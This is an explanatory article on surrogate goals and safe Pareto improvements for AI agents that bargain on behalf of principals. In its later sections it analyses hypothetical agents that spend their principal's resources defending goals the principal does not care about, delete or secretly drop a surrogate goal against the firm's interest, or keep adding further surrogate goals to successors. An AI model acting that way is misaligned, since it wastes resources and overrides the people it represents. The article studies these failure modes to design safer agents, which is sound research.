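# Surrogate goals in bargaining: whether protecting them costs agents resources

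## What a surrogate goal is and what it is meant to prevent

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person or organisation (the principal) gives to an agent that bargains on its behalf (the representative), so that anyone who threatens the representative will aim at something the principal does not care about. Carrying out the threat then does no real harm. Most of the research concerns AI systems that negotiate for people, firms or governments, because a designer can set an AI system's goals far more easily than people can change their own. An agent that makes a threat is the threatener, and the agent it threatens is the target.

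Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The Center's list of work on the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, dates the proposal to 2016. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* introduced the name in 2017 and was the first published account of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, independently considered a similar device in an article on *hyperexistential separation*, the principle that an AI system's design should stay well away from designs that would produce fates worse than death. An AI system that represents human values exactly also implicitly describes the worst outcome by those values, and an extortionist could use that outcome as the most effective threat. Yudkowsky doubted that the device would last, since the altered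 agent might have reason to alter itself again.

### Threats and why both sides lose when one is carried out

A threat is a commitment to do Y unless the target does X. Doing Y would harm the target and leave the threatener worse off too, so the threatener has no interest in it except as a way to influence the target's decision. If the target gives in, the threatener gains some or all of what the target loses, and Y never happens. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, both are worse off and neither gains anything.

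At that point the threatener would do better to drop the threat. But a threatener known for dropping its threats has no leverage, so it has a reason to bind itself beforehand, and AI systems may be unusually good at this. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of an AI system that deploys a subagent with fixed instructions that outsiders can audit. Suppose two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both can end up committed to incompatible demands before either has seen the other's commitment, leading to a conflict that neither wanted. Surrogate goals are meant to limit the damage in cases like this, where bargaining has already failed.

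### The rival, the advertisements and the burned $100

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on agents built from large language models and explains it with an example. A firm has handed some of its decisions to an AI agent. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about the firm unless the firm leaves the local market. This is the default threat, and it targets the firm's original goal, meaning what the firm cared about before anyone thought of surrogate goals.

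The firm can prepare for such a threat by making its agent also care that the rival does not burn $100 of its own money. Burning the money costs the rival as much as the advertisements would, but doesn't affect the firm. The rival can now make the surrogate threat, which is to burn the $100 unless the agent leaves the market. The rival will find this threat worth making only if the agent cares about the burning as much as it cares about the advertisements.

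Suppose that leaving the market costs the firm $200 and brings the rival $150, and that the advertisements would do the firm $300 of damage. These figures are illustrative; only the $100 comes from Oesterheld and colleagues.

| Outcome | Firm (principal) | Firm's agent, with the surrogate goal | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent concedes and the firm leaves the market | −200 | −200 | +150 |
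| Agent refuses the default threat and the rival runs the advertisements | −300 | −300 | −100 |
| Agent refuses the surrogate threat and the rival burns $100 | 0 | −300 | −100 |

Baumann writes the change as U' = U + V, where U is the agent's original utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and V is the added term. In the advertising case, V equals −300 if the rival burns $100 and zero otherwise. In Baumann's own example, an agent that wants money, and wants even more to survive, expects threats against its life. It therefore acquires a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead.

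The size of V determines when the agent concedes to the surrogate threat. An agent that thinks the rival will carry out the default threat with probability *p* expects to lose 300*p* by refusing and 200 by conceding, so it concedes when *p* is above two thirds. With V at −300, the agent applies the same cut-off to the surrogate threat. If V were only −150, the agent would never give up $200 to prevent the burning, and the rival would go back to threatening advertisements. If V were −600, the agent would concede whenever *p* exceeded one third, making the firm easier to extort.

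### What changes for the firm and what does not

An agent with the surrogate goal still concedes by leaving the market when it finds the threat believable enough, and the firm then still loses $200. Baumann says explicitly that a surrogate goal prevents neither this loss nor the danger that a malicious agent grows more powerful from what it extorts. The surrogate goal removes the harm in cases where the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

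Suppose the agent misjudges the rival's resolve and refuses one time in five, and the rival always follows through. Under default threats the firm loses $220 on average, with $160 coming from concessions and $60 from the advertisements. Under surrogate threats it loses only the $160. The rival expects to gain $100 either way, so it has no reason to resist the change. The firm's saving depends on how often threats fail and how much harm they do when carried out. With advertisements that do $300 of damage, the saving is modest. Baumann had in mind threats to kill people, or to do worse, and the harm from carrying out even a few of those could outweigh everything lost through concessions.

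Oesterheld and colleagues compare surrogate goals with two other defences against threats. A firm could commit its agent never to give in, but that would worsen the rival's prospects, and the rival may respond badly. A surrogate goal leaves those prospects unchanged. A firm could also pay the rival a fixed sum to be left in peace, but to set the sum it would have to estimate how the rival would otherwise have behaved. A surrogate goal doesn't require this estimate, because the agent responds to the new threat as it would have responded to the old one.

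If the agent gives the two goals exactly equal weight, a rival that gets the same response to both threats, using the same resources, has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the firm could make its agent somewhat less willing to give in to default threats. But they note that a rival too incompetent to notice the surrogate goal would then face an agent that responds differently to default threats, perhaps for the worse. DiGiovanni describes an alternative in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. This gives the rival a reason to choose the surrogate threat and hardly changes what the agent concedes.

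### Baumann's requirements

Baumann lists four conditions that a surrogate goal should meet, and they have shaped most later discussion.

The first is non-interference, which means that as long as nobody makes a threat, the agent should behave as it would have without the surrogate goal. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur, so an aversion to them should rarely affect what the agent does. Baumann also considers a dormant surrogate goal, which becomes active only when the agent detects a threat.

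The surrogate goal should also be independent of the original goal, so that a threatener cannot target both with one act. An agent that feared for its life and adopted "prevent murder" as its surrogate goal would gain nothing, because murdering the agent would violate both goals.

The third requirement is that the surrogate goal be credible. A threatener chooses what to threaten based on what it believes about the target's goals, so if it thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse, it will keep threatening the original one. In Baumann's view, the target is then no worse off than before, because it still holds its original goal and still responds to threats against it.

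Finally, the change should be threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive to make. If threats become less rewarding, the threatener may punish the change by targeting the original goal, while making them more rewarding encourages more extortion.

Burning money does well on two of these criteria. It does not affect the firm's business, and the rival can make it cost exactly as much as whatever the rival would otherwise have done. The cost of making a platinum sphere, by contrast, changes with mining technology and the demand for platinum, and Baumann concedes that neutrality is hard to maintain when such circumstances shift. Burning money does worse than the sphere on non-interference, because people sometimes burn money for reasons unrelated to threats.

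### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals belong to a wider family of arrangements called safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if no party is worse off under it and, in the usual definition, at least one is better off. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the concept. It considers principals that delegate a decision to representatives because they trust the representatives' judgement above their own. Such principals cannot say in advance what their representatives will do, since they would have little need to delegate if they could.

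Their main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both commissions send an army to demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If one demands and the other yields, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and if both yield, each gets 1. The commissions could also leave their armies at home and send only a political leader to make the demand. But a country with an army ready gets 5 against an unarmed neighbour, which gets −5, so neither commission would go unarmed.

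Each parliament now publicly instructs its commission to stay unarmed and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, on condition that the other parliament does the same. The commissions face the same payoffs as before under different labels, so we would expect them to play the same way. When they would have gone to war, the two leaders now claim the same desert instead, an outcome that is actually worth 1 to each country.

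Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game the representatives receive instead, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play Γ. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty for every principal, where u is the principal's real utility, not the one in the instructions. To find such games, Oesterheld and Conitzer need to assume that representatives never choose an action that does worse than some other available action whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

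The game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each commission demands the desert with probability one quarter. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and replacing it with the harmless clash raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments do not need to believe this or any other forecast to prefer the new instructions, because whatever the commissions would have done, the instructions make no outcome worse and one outcome much better.

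That robustness is why these improvements are called "safe", and it matters most when the parties disagree about what would happen otherwise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who dares and who swerves, because each thinks it would be giving something up. Even a player who privately expected to swerve would have a motive to deny it. An SPI avoids this dispute because players with conflicting expectations can still agree that the new game is better.

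The false value of −3 on an unarmed clash works much like a surrogate goal that both sides hold. In the advertising dispute, only the firm changes its representative, while the rival switches threats. DiGiovanni therefore treats the two moves together as an approximate SPI, in which the target adopts a surrogate goal and the threatener uses surrogate threats whenever carrying them out would take fewer of its resources. An SPI does not have to involve goals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the term more broadly, as any transformation of the parties' strategies that guarantees a Pareto improvement. This includes agreements to replace a harmful joint outcome after the representatives have made their choices.

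A surrogate goal, though, does change what an agent wants. In the last row of the table, the rival burns $100 and the firm loses nothing, but the firm's agent counts a loss of 300. The agent may therefore act to prevent money from being burned even when no one has made a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the worry that an agent averse to burning money might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. Those resources would come from the firm, which has no interest in the matter. An agent that really holds a goal will defend it, and the question is how much of its principal's resources it would use to do so.

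## Why an agent would spend resources protecting a surrogate goal

One objection to surrogate goals is that agents may spend resources protecting them and become less competitive as a result. Suppose a principal makes its agent as afraid of water guns as of real ones. A robber can now threaten the agent with a water gun and get the same response as with a real gun, but if the robber shoots, the agent only gets wet. However, the agent is afraid of water guns all the time, not just during robberies, and it may conclude that the best way to avoid getting wet is to campaign for a ban. The campaign uses the principal's money, even though the principal has nothing against water guns, while a competitor whose agent has no such fear can put the same money into its business.

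An agent that campaigns to protect its surrogate goal is acting consistently with that goal. DiGiovanni writes that a surrogate goal makes an agent *terminally* disprefer some outcome, meaning that the agent dislikes the outcome for its own sake. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the outcome whenever the reduction in risk is worth more to it than the resources required. Baumann writes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent would ideally not waste resources on pursuing a surrogate goal. This is difficult to achieve because pursuing a goal is normally part of having one.

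There are two tentative replies to the objection. First, a better design might avoid the problem. The agent could fear water guns only when they are held by people who have agreed to use them in place of real ones, and not when children play with them by a swimming pool. This would remove most of its motive for a general ban, though it would still have a reason to disarm or avoid the people who had signed the agreement. Second, the problem may not arise with an action override, in which the principals agree to replace a harmful joint outcome with a milder one after their representatives have chosen. An override doesn't change the representatives' goals, so it gives them nothing new to protect.

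A similar question came up in the discussion of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a forum post on the risk that AI causes extreme suffering. A reader considered an AI system for which the best outcome is utopia, the second-worst is torture throughout the universe, and the worst is a stack of 189 boxes arranged a particular way on a certain table. Anyone could stack the boxes, and someone would surely try it to see what happened. The reader asked whether the system would then have badly conflicting priorities, since it might accept a poorer version of utopia to reduce the risk of someone stacking the boxes.

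A respondent called this a known problem and described surrogate goals as a promising research direction that was not ready to deploy. The respondent considered choosing a surrogate outcome that takes nearly as many resources to bring about as the disaster it replaces. This would deter people who might cause it as a joke, but not a threatener with enough resources to cause the disaster. The respondent also thought the system would need to be a good satisficer, meaning an agent that stops once things are good enough. A satisficer could accept a small risk of the surrogate outcome and continue its work.

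### Four kinds of protective spending

An agent may spend some resources preventing violations of its surrogate goal that nobody intends as a threat. For example, an agent with the surrogate goal of keeping money from being burned might campaign against artists who burn banknotes. To test for such behavior, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could keep money from burning although nobody was using the fire to extort anything. They made some scenarios tricky by using the word "threat" for a danger that involves no extortion, as when a bush fire threatens a house with cash inside. They compared how likely a language model was to take the money-saving action with and without the surrogate goal.

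When a prompt simply told the model to adopt the surrogate goal, its probability of making a given choice when there was no threat changed by a little over 5 percentage points if it reasoned step by step before answering, and by more than 10 points if it answered at once. Oesterheld and colleagues think the larger change would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The test is evidence that a surrogate goal can affect behaviour when there is no threat, but it does not measure the cost to a principal, because it counted changes in either direction and recorded choices instead of sums of money.

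An agent can also try to weaken potential threateners in advance by lobbying for laws against them, buying them out or disarming them. For ordinary goals, other people do much of this work. Baumann points out that death threats are illegal but making a platinum sphere is not, so an agent that wants protection from spheres cannot rely on the police and would have to arrange it alone. The agent may also lose allies. In another of Baumann's examples, an agent's relatives also want it to stay alive, but each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. Relatives who would have helped defend the agent's life then have no reason to help protect it from spheres. If many agents shared one surrogate goal, they could share the work of defending it, and Baumann suggests that they might even be powerful enough to prohibit threats against it.

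A third kind of spending makes the surrogate goal harder to threaten, either by hiding it or by making it harder to violate. Baumann notes that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a strong incentive to keep it secret, because anyone who learns of it can use it for extortion. Secrecy takes effort, and it also defeats the purpose, since a threatener who doesn't know about the surrogate goal will threaten the original one. Making the goal harder to violate has a similar drawback. If an agent's surrogate goal were to prevent platinum spheres, it could buy up the world's platinum, but spheres would then be so expensive to make that extortionists would go back to threatening its life.

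This limits what an agent gains from hardening its surrogate goal, if it thinks ahead. An agent that cares equally about both goals gains almost nothing by moving threats from one to the other, but its principal could lose a great deal. For example, such an agent may ban water guns to avoid accidental soakings, which would leave its principal facing real guns again.

The remaining kind of spending comes after a threat, when the agent may look for a countermeasure instead of conceding or simply refusing. For instance, a firm's agent might ask a court to freeze the account of a rival that has threatened to burn money. Baumann mentions that choosing an uncommon surrogate goal might make sense because fewer threats would target it, so agents would waste fewer resources responding to them.

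A remedy for one reason to spend resources may not address another. Choosing a surrogate outcome that almost never occurs by chance gives the agent little reason to guard against accidents, but it doesn't reduce the agent's spending in response to threats.

### How much the agent would spend

A small model, invented here for illustration, shows when protection is worthwhile for the agent and how much of it the agent would buy. Let *x* be the amount the agent spends on protection, and let *w* be the weight of the surrogate goal, meaning how much the agent would give up to avoid a certain violation. Both are in the same units. Without protection, the probability of a violation is *p₀*. Each unit of spending removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, and *k* measures how effective the spending is. The agent chooses *x* to minimise

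x + w·p₀·exp(−kx)

The first term is the spending itself and the second is the loss that the agent still expects from violations. When the agent has spent nothing, a small amount of spending reduces the expected loss at a rate of k·w·p₀ per unit. If this product is below 1, protection costs more than it saves and the agent buys none. If the product is above 1, the agent keeps spending until a further unit would only just pay for itself, which happens when k·w·p₀·exp(−kx) = 1. Solving for *x* gives

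x\* = ln(k·w·p₀)/k if k·w·p₀ > 1, and x\* = 0 otherwise.

With a weight of 1,000 and a *k* of 0.5, each unit of spending removes about 39% of the remaining risk, and the agent spends only if the probability of a violation is above 0.002. At a probability of 0.05, the product is 25 and the agent spends about 6.4 units, while at 0.001 the product is 0.5 and it spends nothing.

By its own standards, the agent that spends 6.4 units on protection is better off. Its expected loss falls from 50 units to 8.4, including the spending and the 2 units of risk that remain. But its principal is 6.4 units worse off, because a violation would not have harmed the principal.

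| Weight *w* | Effectiveness *k* | Probability without protection *p₀* | Spending *x\** | Probability with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 20.3 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

An agent spends the most on protecting a surrogate goal when protection works only moderately well. An agent that can do almost nothing about violations doesn't try, and one with a very effective defence needs only a little of it. Making the goal a thousand times more important to the agent only roughly triples its spending.

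That last result depends on how quickly the returns to protection diminish. Suppose instead that spending *x* reduces the probability to p₀/(1 + kx), so that the remaining risk becomes harder to remove as spending rises. The agent then spends (√(k·w·p₀) − 1)/k. The threshold is the same, because the first bit of spending is as effective as before. But a weight of 1,000 now leads to spending of 8 units, and a weight of 1,000,000 to about 314. An AI system that regards a stack of boxes as the worst thing in the universe has an enormous *w*, and people who stack boxes as a prank make *p₀* high as well. Its spending might be tolerable or ruinous, depending on how effectively spending prevents people from stacking boxes.

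The stakes are much lower in the advertising dispute, where the firm's agent counts a loss of 300 if the rival burns $100. If each dollar spent on protection removes about 1% of the remaining risk, the agent spends nothing unless the probability that the rival burns the money is above one third. Even at one half, it spends only about $41.

### Threats raise the probability of a violation

In the model, *p₀* covers every way in which a violation could come about. For a platinum sphere of one exact size, the risk of an accident is negligible, and an agent with only accidents to fear would ignore the matter. But the whole point of a surrogate goal is to attract threats, and a threat that fails ends in a violation. The probability is therefore closer to

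p₀ = a + t·r·c

where *a* is the probability of an accident, *t* the probability that somebody makes a threat against the surrogate goal, *r* the probability that the agent refuses, and *c* the probability that the threatener then follows through.

Suppose an accident has probability 0.001, a threat has probability 0.25, the agent refuses one threat in five, and the threatener always carries out a refused threat. The probability of a violation is then 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.051. With the weight and effectiveness used above, the agent would spend nothing on protection if accidents were the only risk, but the risk from threats leads it to spend about 6.5 units. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to protect a surrogate goal that is better at attracting threats.

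This formula leaves out part of the agent's motive, because threats also cost the agent money when it concedes. In the advertising dispute, an agent that refuses one time in five counts an average loss of $220 per surrogate threat, of which the firm bears only the $160 from concessions. Suppose the agent can stop the rival from making threats of either kind. If this costs less than $160 per threat prevented, the firm gains from the spending too. The firm and its agent disagree only about measures that cost between $160 and $220 per threat prevented, which the agent would pay for and the firm would not.

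So some of the agent's spending against threats benefits the principal. Concessions are a loss to the principal whichever goal the threatener targets, so a defence that prevents them has value. The principal gains nothing from spending that only prevents violations of the surrogate goal. In the advertising dispute, these violations account for little more than a quarter of the agent's loss. With threats to kill, the harm would be much greater relative to the concession, and the principal and agent could disagree much more.

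### What the agent would have spent anyway

An agent without a surrogate goal still spends resources protecting its original goal. An agent afraid only of real guns may campaign for gun control, and a firm that expects negative advertisements may keep lawyers ready to sue over them. The extra spending due to a surrogate goal is therefore what the agent spends with it minus what the agent would have spent without it.

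The same model can give a rough idea of this difference. If threats against the original goal create a 0.05 probability of harm before the change, the agent spends 6.4 units on defence. If all of these threats then move to the surrogate goal, the agent no longer needs to defend the original goal and defends the surrogate instead. A small risk of accidents brings the probability that the surrogate goal is violated to 0.051.

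| | Spending on the original goal | Spending on the surrogate goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 6.4 | none | 6.4 |
| All threats move to the surrogate goal | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half of the threats move | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |

When all the threats move to the surrogate goal, the agent's total spending rises by only 0.04 units before rounding, because the 6.5 units it spends on the surrogate goal replace almost the same amount of spending on its original goal. When only half of the threats move, total spending rises by more than half, because the agent has two goals to defend and the first units of defence do the most good on each. This assumes that defending one goal does nothing for the other. The agent would not need to spend twice on a defence that protects both, such as a reputation for suing extortionists.

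Some threats may well target the surrogate goal and others the original. Baumann observes that threateners often have private information about the resources they would need to act against each goal. Even if the target designed its surrogate goal to be easier to threaten, some threateners will still find the original more convenient. The target cannot tell which threateners these are, so it has to maintain its old defences alongside the new ones.

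A principal that forbids its agent to defend the surrogate goal, on the ground that a violation does no harm, may save money on defence but makes threats more attractive. In the advertising dispute, the rival gains $100 on average from each threat. Suppose the firm's lawyers cost $30 a year and make any hostile campaign $120 more expensive for the rival to prepare. The rival would then lose $20 on average by making a threat, so it makes none. If the firm adopts a surrogate goal, dismisses its lawyers and does nothing to hinder threats to burn money, the rival again gains $100 on average from each threat. The firm saves $30 a year but loses an average of $160 in concessions each time the rival makes the threat.

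Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal be threatener-neutral rules out this kind of saving. To remain as hard to threaten as before, the agent may have to use as many resources defending something worthless to its principal as it once used defending something valuable.

The principal's own conduct before deployment also matters. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld on a person who plans to hand their resources to an AI system in twenty years. Oesterheld thinks it would be a problem if that person made many decisions differently in the meantime because they knew they would be using surrogate goals. Neglecting ordinary defences would be one such decision. A firm becomes an easier target whether it dismisses its lawyers a year before it deploys its agent or afterwards.

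The agent should therefore aim to defend the surrogate goal as it would have defended the original one, and no more. This requires a way to work out which defence of the surrogate goal corresponds to which defence of the original.

### A defence with no obvious counterpart

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which this correspondence fails. A firm facing a negative advertising campaign can concede, refuse, or run a positive campaign to counteract the damage. If the rival threatens to burn money instead, the corresponding response is unclear, since no advertisement can undo the burning.

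Suppose, using invented figures, that a positive campaign costs $80 and repairs $200 of the $300 damage that the negative advertisements would do. Refusing the threat then costs the firm at most $180 ($80 for the campaign plus $100 for the remaining damage). Leaving the market costs $200, so the agent never concedes, and a rival that understands this has no reason to make the threat.

The firm now gives its agent a surrogate goal with a weight of 300, equal to the full damage from the advertisements. The agent cannot repair the harm it sees in burned money, so it concedes whenever it thinks the rival is more than two thirds likely to carry out the threat. The surrogate goal has therefore made the firm vulnerable to a form of extortion that did not work on it before.

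The firm could lower the weight to 180, the most it would have lost after running its own campaign. This works in the example because the agent again refuses every threat. But the right weight depends on how much a positive campaign would cost and achieve in each dispute, which the designer would have to estimate in advance or trust the agent to estimate. Surrogate goals were attractive partly because the principal didn't have to assess how bargaining would otherwise have gone, and this solution makes part of that assessment necessary again.

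Alternatively, the firm could give its agent an artificial countermeasure. The agent might regard an $80 payment to some useless project as repairing two thirds of the harm from burned money. It would then respond to the surrogate threat much as it would have responded to the default threat. The $80 would be wasted, but if the rival followed through, the firm would lose only that amount, instead of the $180 it would have lost by refusing the default threat. Making the countermeasure free would save the $80, but the agent would then resist surrogate threats more easily than default threats, giving the rival a reason to go back to threatening advertisements.

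Oesterheld and colleagues leave the problem open. Their experiments avoid it because the agents can only give in or refuse, so each response to a default threat has an exact counterpart for a surrogate threat. They expect surrogate goals to be harder to implement and evaluate when agents have a wider range of choices, because researchers can no longer say exactly what behaviour they want. A similar difficulty arises when a default threat would draw in a third party but a simple surrogate threat would not affect that party. The target may have been counting on the third party's help, and the threatener may have been worried about it.

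One proposal is to evaluate agents with surrogate goals by measuring how much other agents can extract from them using each kind of threat, without having to match individual responses. But two agents could lose the same amount to extortion while one spent far more on defence, so the test would also have to record what each agent spends.

### Adding up the costs and benefits

Whether a surrogate goal is worth having depends on more than protective spending. For the principal, the whole account is

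net benefit = harm avoided + original defence saved − protective spending − extra concessions − upkeep.

The harm avoided is the damage that failed threats would have done to the original goal. The original defence saved is the resources the agent no longer needs to spend protecting that goal, because threats now target the surrogate. Listing this saving separately from spending on the surrogate's protection makes it easier to compare the agent's behaviour with what it did before.

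An agent makes extra concessions if its surrogate goal makes extortion easier. Baumann argues that if both sides knew everything about each other's costs, the target would need to make surrogate threats only infinitesimally more attractive than default threats. With private information, the target has to offer threateners more to be reasonably sure that they will switch. Offering more deflects more threats but weakens the target's bargaining position.

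Upkeep is the work of maintaining the arrangement. If the price of platinum falls, for example, someone has to adjust the surrogate goal to keep it from becoming an easier target. The principal may also have to convince outsiders that its agent really holds the goal, and some of what the agent spends protecting the goal may help signal this.

The advertising dispute again provides an example, with invented figures. Suppose the firm saves $30 a year on its old defences, its agent spends $35 a year protecting the surrogate goal, and upkeep costs $10. The surrogate goal removes the damage from advertisements, which would have averaged $60 per threat. But the agent now concedes to 82% of threats instead of 80%, which costs the firm another $4 per threat.

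| | One threat a year | One threat every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +60 | +6 |
| Original defence saved | +30 | +30 |
| Protective spending | −35 | −35 |
| Extra concessions | −4 | −0.40 |
| Upkeep | −10 | −10 |
| Net benefit per year | +41 | −9.40 |

The firm pays for protection and upkeep every year but benefits only when a threat would have failed. With these figures, the surrogate goal pays for itself if threats come more often than about once every four years. If they are rarer, the firm loses a little each year, and these losses may compound in a competitive market.

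A surrogate goal is easier to justify when threats are more destructive. If the advertisements would do $3,000 of damage and the agent still refused one threat in five, it would avoid $600 of harm per threat. With the other figures unchanged, a threat every forty years or so would be enough to justify the surrogate goal. The other figures would change somewhat, because a goal that stands in for a larger harm needs a larger weight, and the agent would spend more to protect it. But in both versions of the spending model, protective spending grows more slowly than the weight once the weight is large, while the harm avoided grows in proportion to the damage.

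This favours surrogate goals where the potential harm is greatest, as long as some threats still fail. An agent that fears a catastrophe may concede to nearly every threat it finds at all believable. The surrogate goal then prevents harm only in the few cases where the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, while the principal constantly spends resources protecting and maintaining the goal.

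## Whether the agent would delete the goal or shield it with another

An agent that can edit its own goals, or choose the goals of a successor, may not need lawyers or lobbyists to defend a surrogate goal. It could delete the goal, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it, or add another surrogate goal to draw threats away from it. Both options take few resources, but deletion may expose the principal to the original threats again, and an agent that adds one surrogate goal to protect another may have no reason to stop adding more.

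### Yudkowsky's argument for deletion

Yudkowsky argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that a surrogate goal would not last in an AI system that can decide what its successor will want. In his notation, which differs from Baumann's, V is the original utility function, W is the surrogate goal, and the AI maximises U = V + W.

In his example, the worst possible event under W is that a particular number is written on a piece of paper. The number is 17 plus the output of a standard formula applied to the text "Nopenopenope". An extortionist would then threaten to write the number instead of threatening people. W would also help if a cosmic ray hit the AI's hardware and reversed the sign of U, so that the AI pursued whatever it had been built to avoid. The AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than other ways for an AI to destroy everything and much better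 than filling the universe with suffering.

The AI wants to prevent the number from being written. The only likely reason anyone would write it is that the AI's own utility function singles it out as the worst outcome. A successor that cares only about V would remove that reason, so the AI builds one without W. The designer added W because describing a terrible outcome to an AI makes that outcome more likely, and the AI has applied the same reasoning to W. Yudkowsky calls such a utility function reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent with it would choose a different one.

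This is unusual, because agents normally have a reason to keep their goals. An agent that wants money would not build a successor that is indifferent to money, since the successor would earn less of it. With W, the successor's indifference keeps the number from being written. The AI can delete W while still caring about it, because deleting W is the best way to satisfy it. Yudkowsky briefly considers choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway, which would give the AI a reason to keep W.

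He prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of an early AI's goals. In the comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same article, a reader objects that this does not solve the problem, because a designer would leave these outcomes out to resist blackmail and random errors, and an AI would have the same reasons to change its own utility function. The reader adds that such an AI would not care whether it caused an ordinary existential catastrophe or a far worse one.

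### Where the threats go after deletion

Yudkowsky is right that nobody would write the number if the AI did not care about it. But an extortionist who wants something from the AI still wants it after the AI deletes W, and can go back to threatening V. Whether the AI gains by deleting W therefore depends on how bad it considers threats against V.

In Yudkowsky's example, W describes the outcome the AI considers worst, so the AI would rather face a threat of mass torture than a threat to write on a piece of paper. That preference is disastrous for its principal.

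Oesterheld and colleagues instead give the two goals equal weight, which in the advertising dispute means a weight of 300. The table compares the average loss per threat at this weight and at heavier ones, assuming as before that the agent refuses one threat in five and the rival always follows through. The rival is also assumed to return to threatening advertisements once the surrogate goal is gone. The agent judges both options by the goals it has before the deletion.

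| Weight of the surrogate goal | Agent's loss if it keeps the goal | Agent's loss if it deletes the goal | Firm's loss if the agent keeps the goal | Firm's loss if the agent deletes the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 220 | 220 | 160 | 220 |
| 303 | 220.60 | 220 | 160 | 220 |
| 3,000 | 760 | 220 | 160 | 220 |

With equal weights, the agent gains nothing by deleting the goal. It also saves little on defence, because its successor would have to defend the original goal instead. If the surrogate goal weighs 1% more, which is one way to make the rival prefer threatening it, the agent gains 60 cents per threat by deleting it, and even a small cost of changing its goals would outweigh that. At ten times the weight, the agent gains $540 per threat and has a strong reason to delete the goal. In practice, it would also refuse less often at that weight, but the rival could then demand more. In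 every row, deletion costs the firm the $60 per threat that the surrogate goal was saving it.

Even with equal weights, the agent may delete the surrogate goal against the firm's interest if the goal attracts threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose the agent expects ten threats to burn money if it keeps the goal, but only eight threats of advertisements if it deletes the goal. Deletion lowers the agent's expected loss from $2,200 to $1,760, so the agent deletes the goal, but the firm's loss rises from $1,600 to $1,760. If deletion left only six threats, the firm's loss would fall to $1,320, and the firm would benefit too. The agent therefore deletes the goal too readily when surrogate threats are somewhat easier to make than default threats, which is another reason for Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal be threatener-neutral.

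The agent must also let potential threateners know about the deletion. If it deleted the goal secretly, the rival would still threaten to burn money, the successor would refuse every time, and the rival would burn it. The old agent would count this as a loss of 300 per threat instead of 220. The firm would welcome this, at least until the rival found out, but the agent makes the decision, and it really minds the burning.

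So the instability is serious for a surrogate goal if the agent considers having it thwarted worse than anything else, and much weaker if the goal has the same weight as the original and attracts as many threats. Whether the designer built the goal in from the start or added it later doesn't matter here, since the agent makes its choice afterwards.

### A surrogate goal for the surrogate goal

Baumann points out that the modified agent could also give its successor another surrogate goal, such as an aversion to a certain pattern of coloured tiles, and hope that extortionists will threaten to make that pattern instead. It would have reason to, because once it really dislikes platinum spheres, a threat to make one is as bad for it as a threat to its life was before.

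Equal weights do not remove this incentive. In the advertising dispute, the agent loses $60 per threat on average because the rival sometimes burns the money. If a new surrogate goal draws the threats away, the agent's loss falls from $220 to $160, as the firm's did when it introduced the first one. But the successor now cares about violations of the new goal and can save the same $60 by adding a third surrogate goal, and each later successor can do the same.

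The respondent in the forum discussion of AI hell remembered Oesterheld worrying that an AI might create an infinite series of surrogate goals, each protecting the one before. This secondhand recollection is weak evidence of what Oesterheld thinks, but the worry follows directly from Baumann's point.

Adding a series of surrogate goals, unlike deleting one, does not send threats back to the original goal. The principal cares about neither spheres nor tiles, so it makes no difference to the principal which of them an extortionist threatens. The principal loses money because each change has a cost. Suppose the firm expects ten threats and the first surrogate goal saves it $600. If each goal costs $10 to design and announce, then by the sixtieth goal the firm has spent everything the first one saved. This could happen quickly, because a successor can add the next goal before anyone has made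 a threat.

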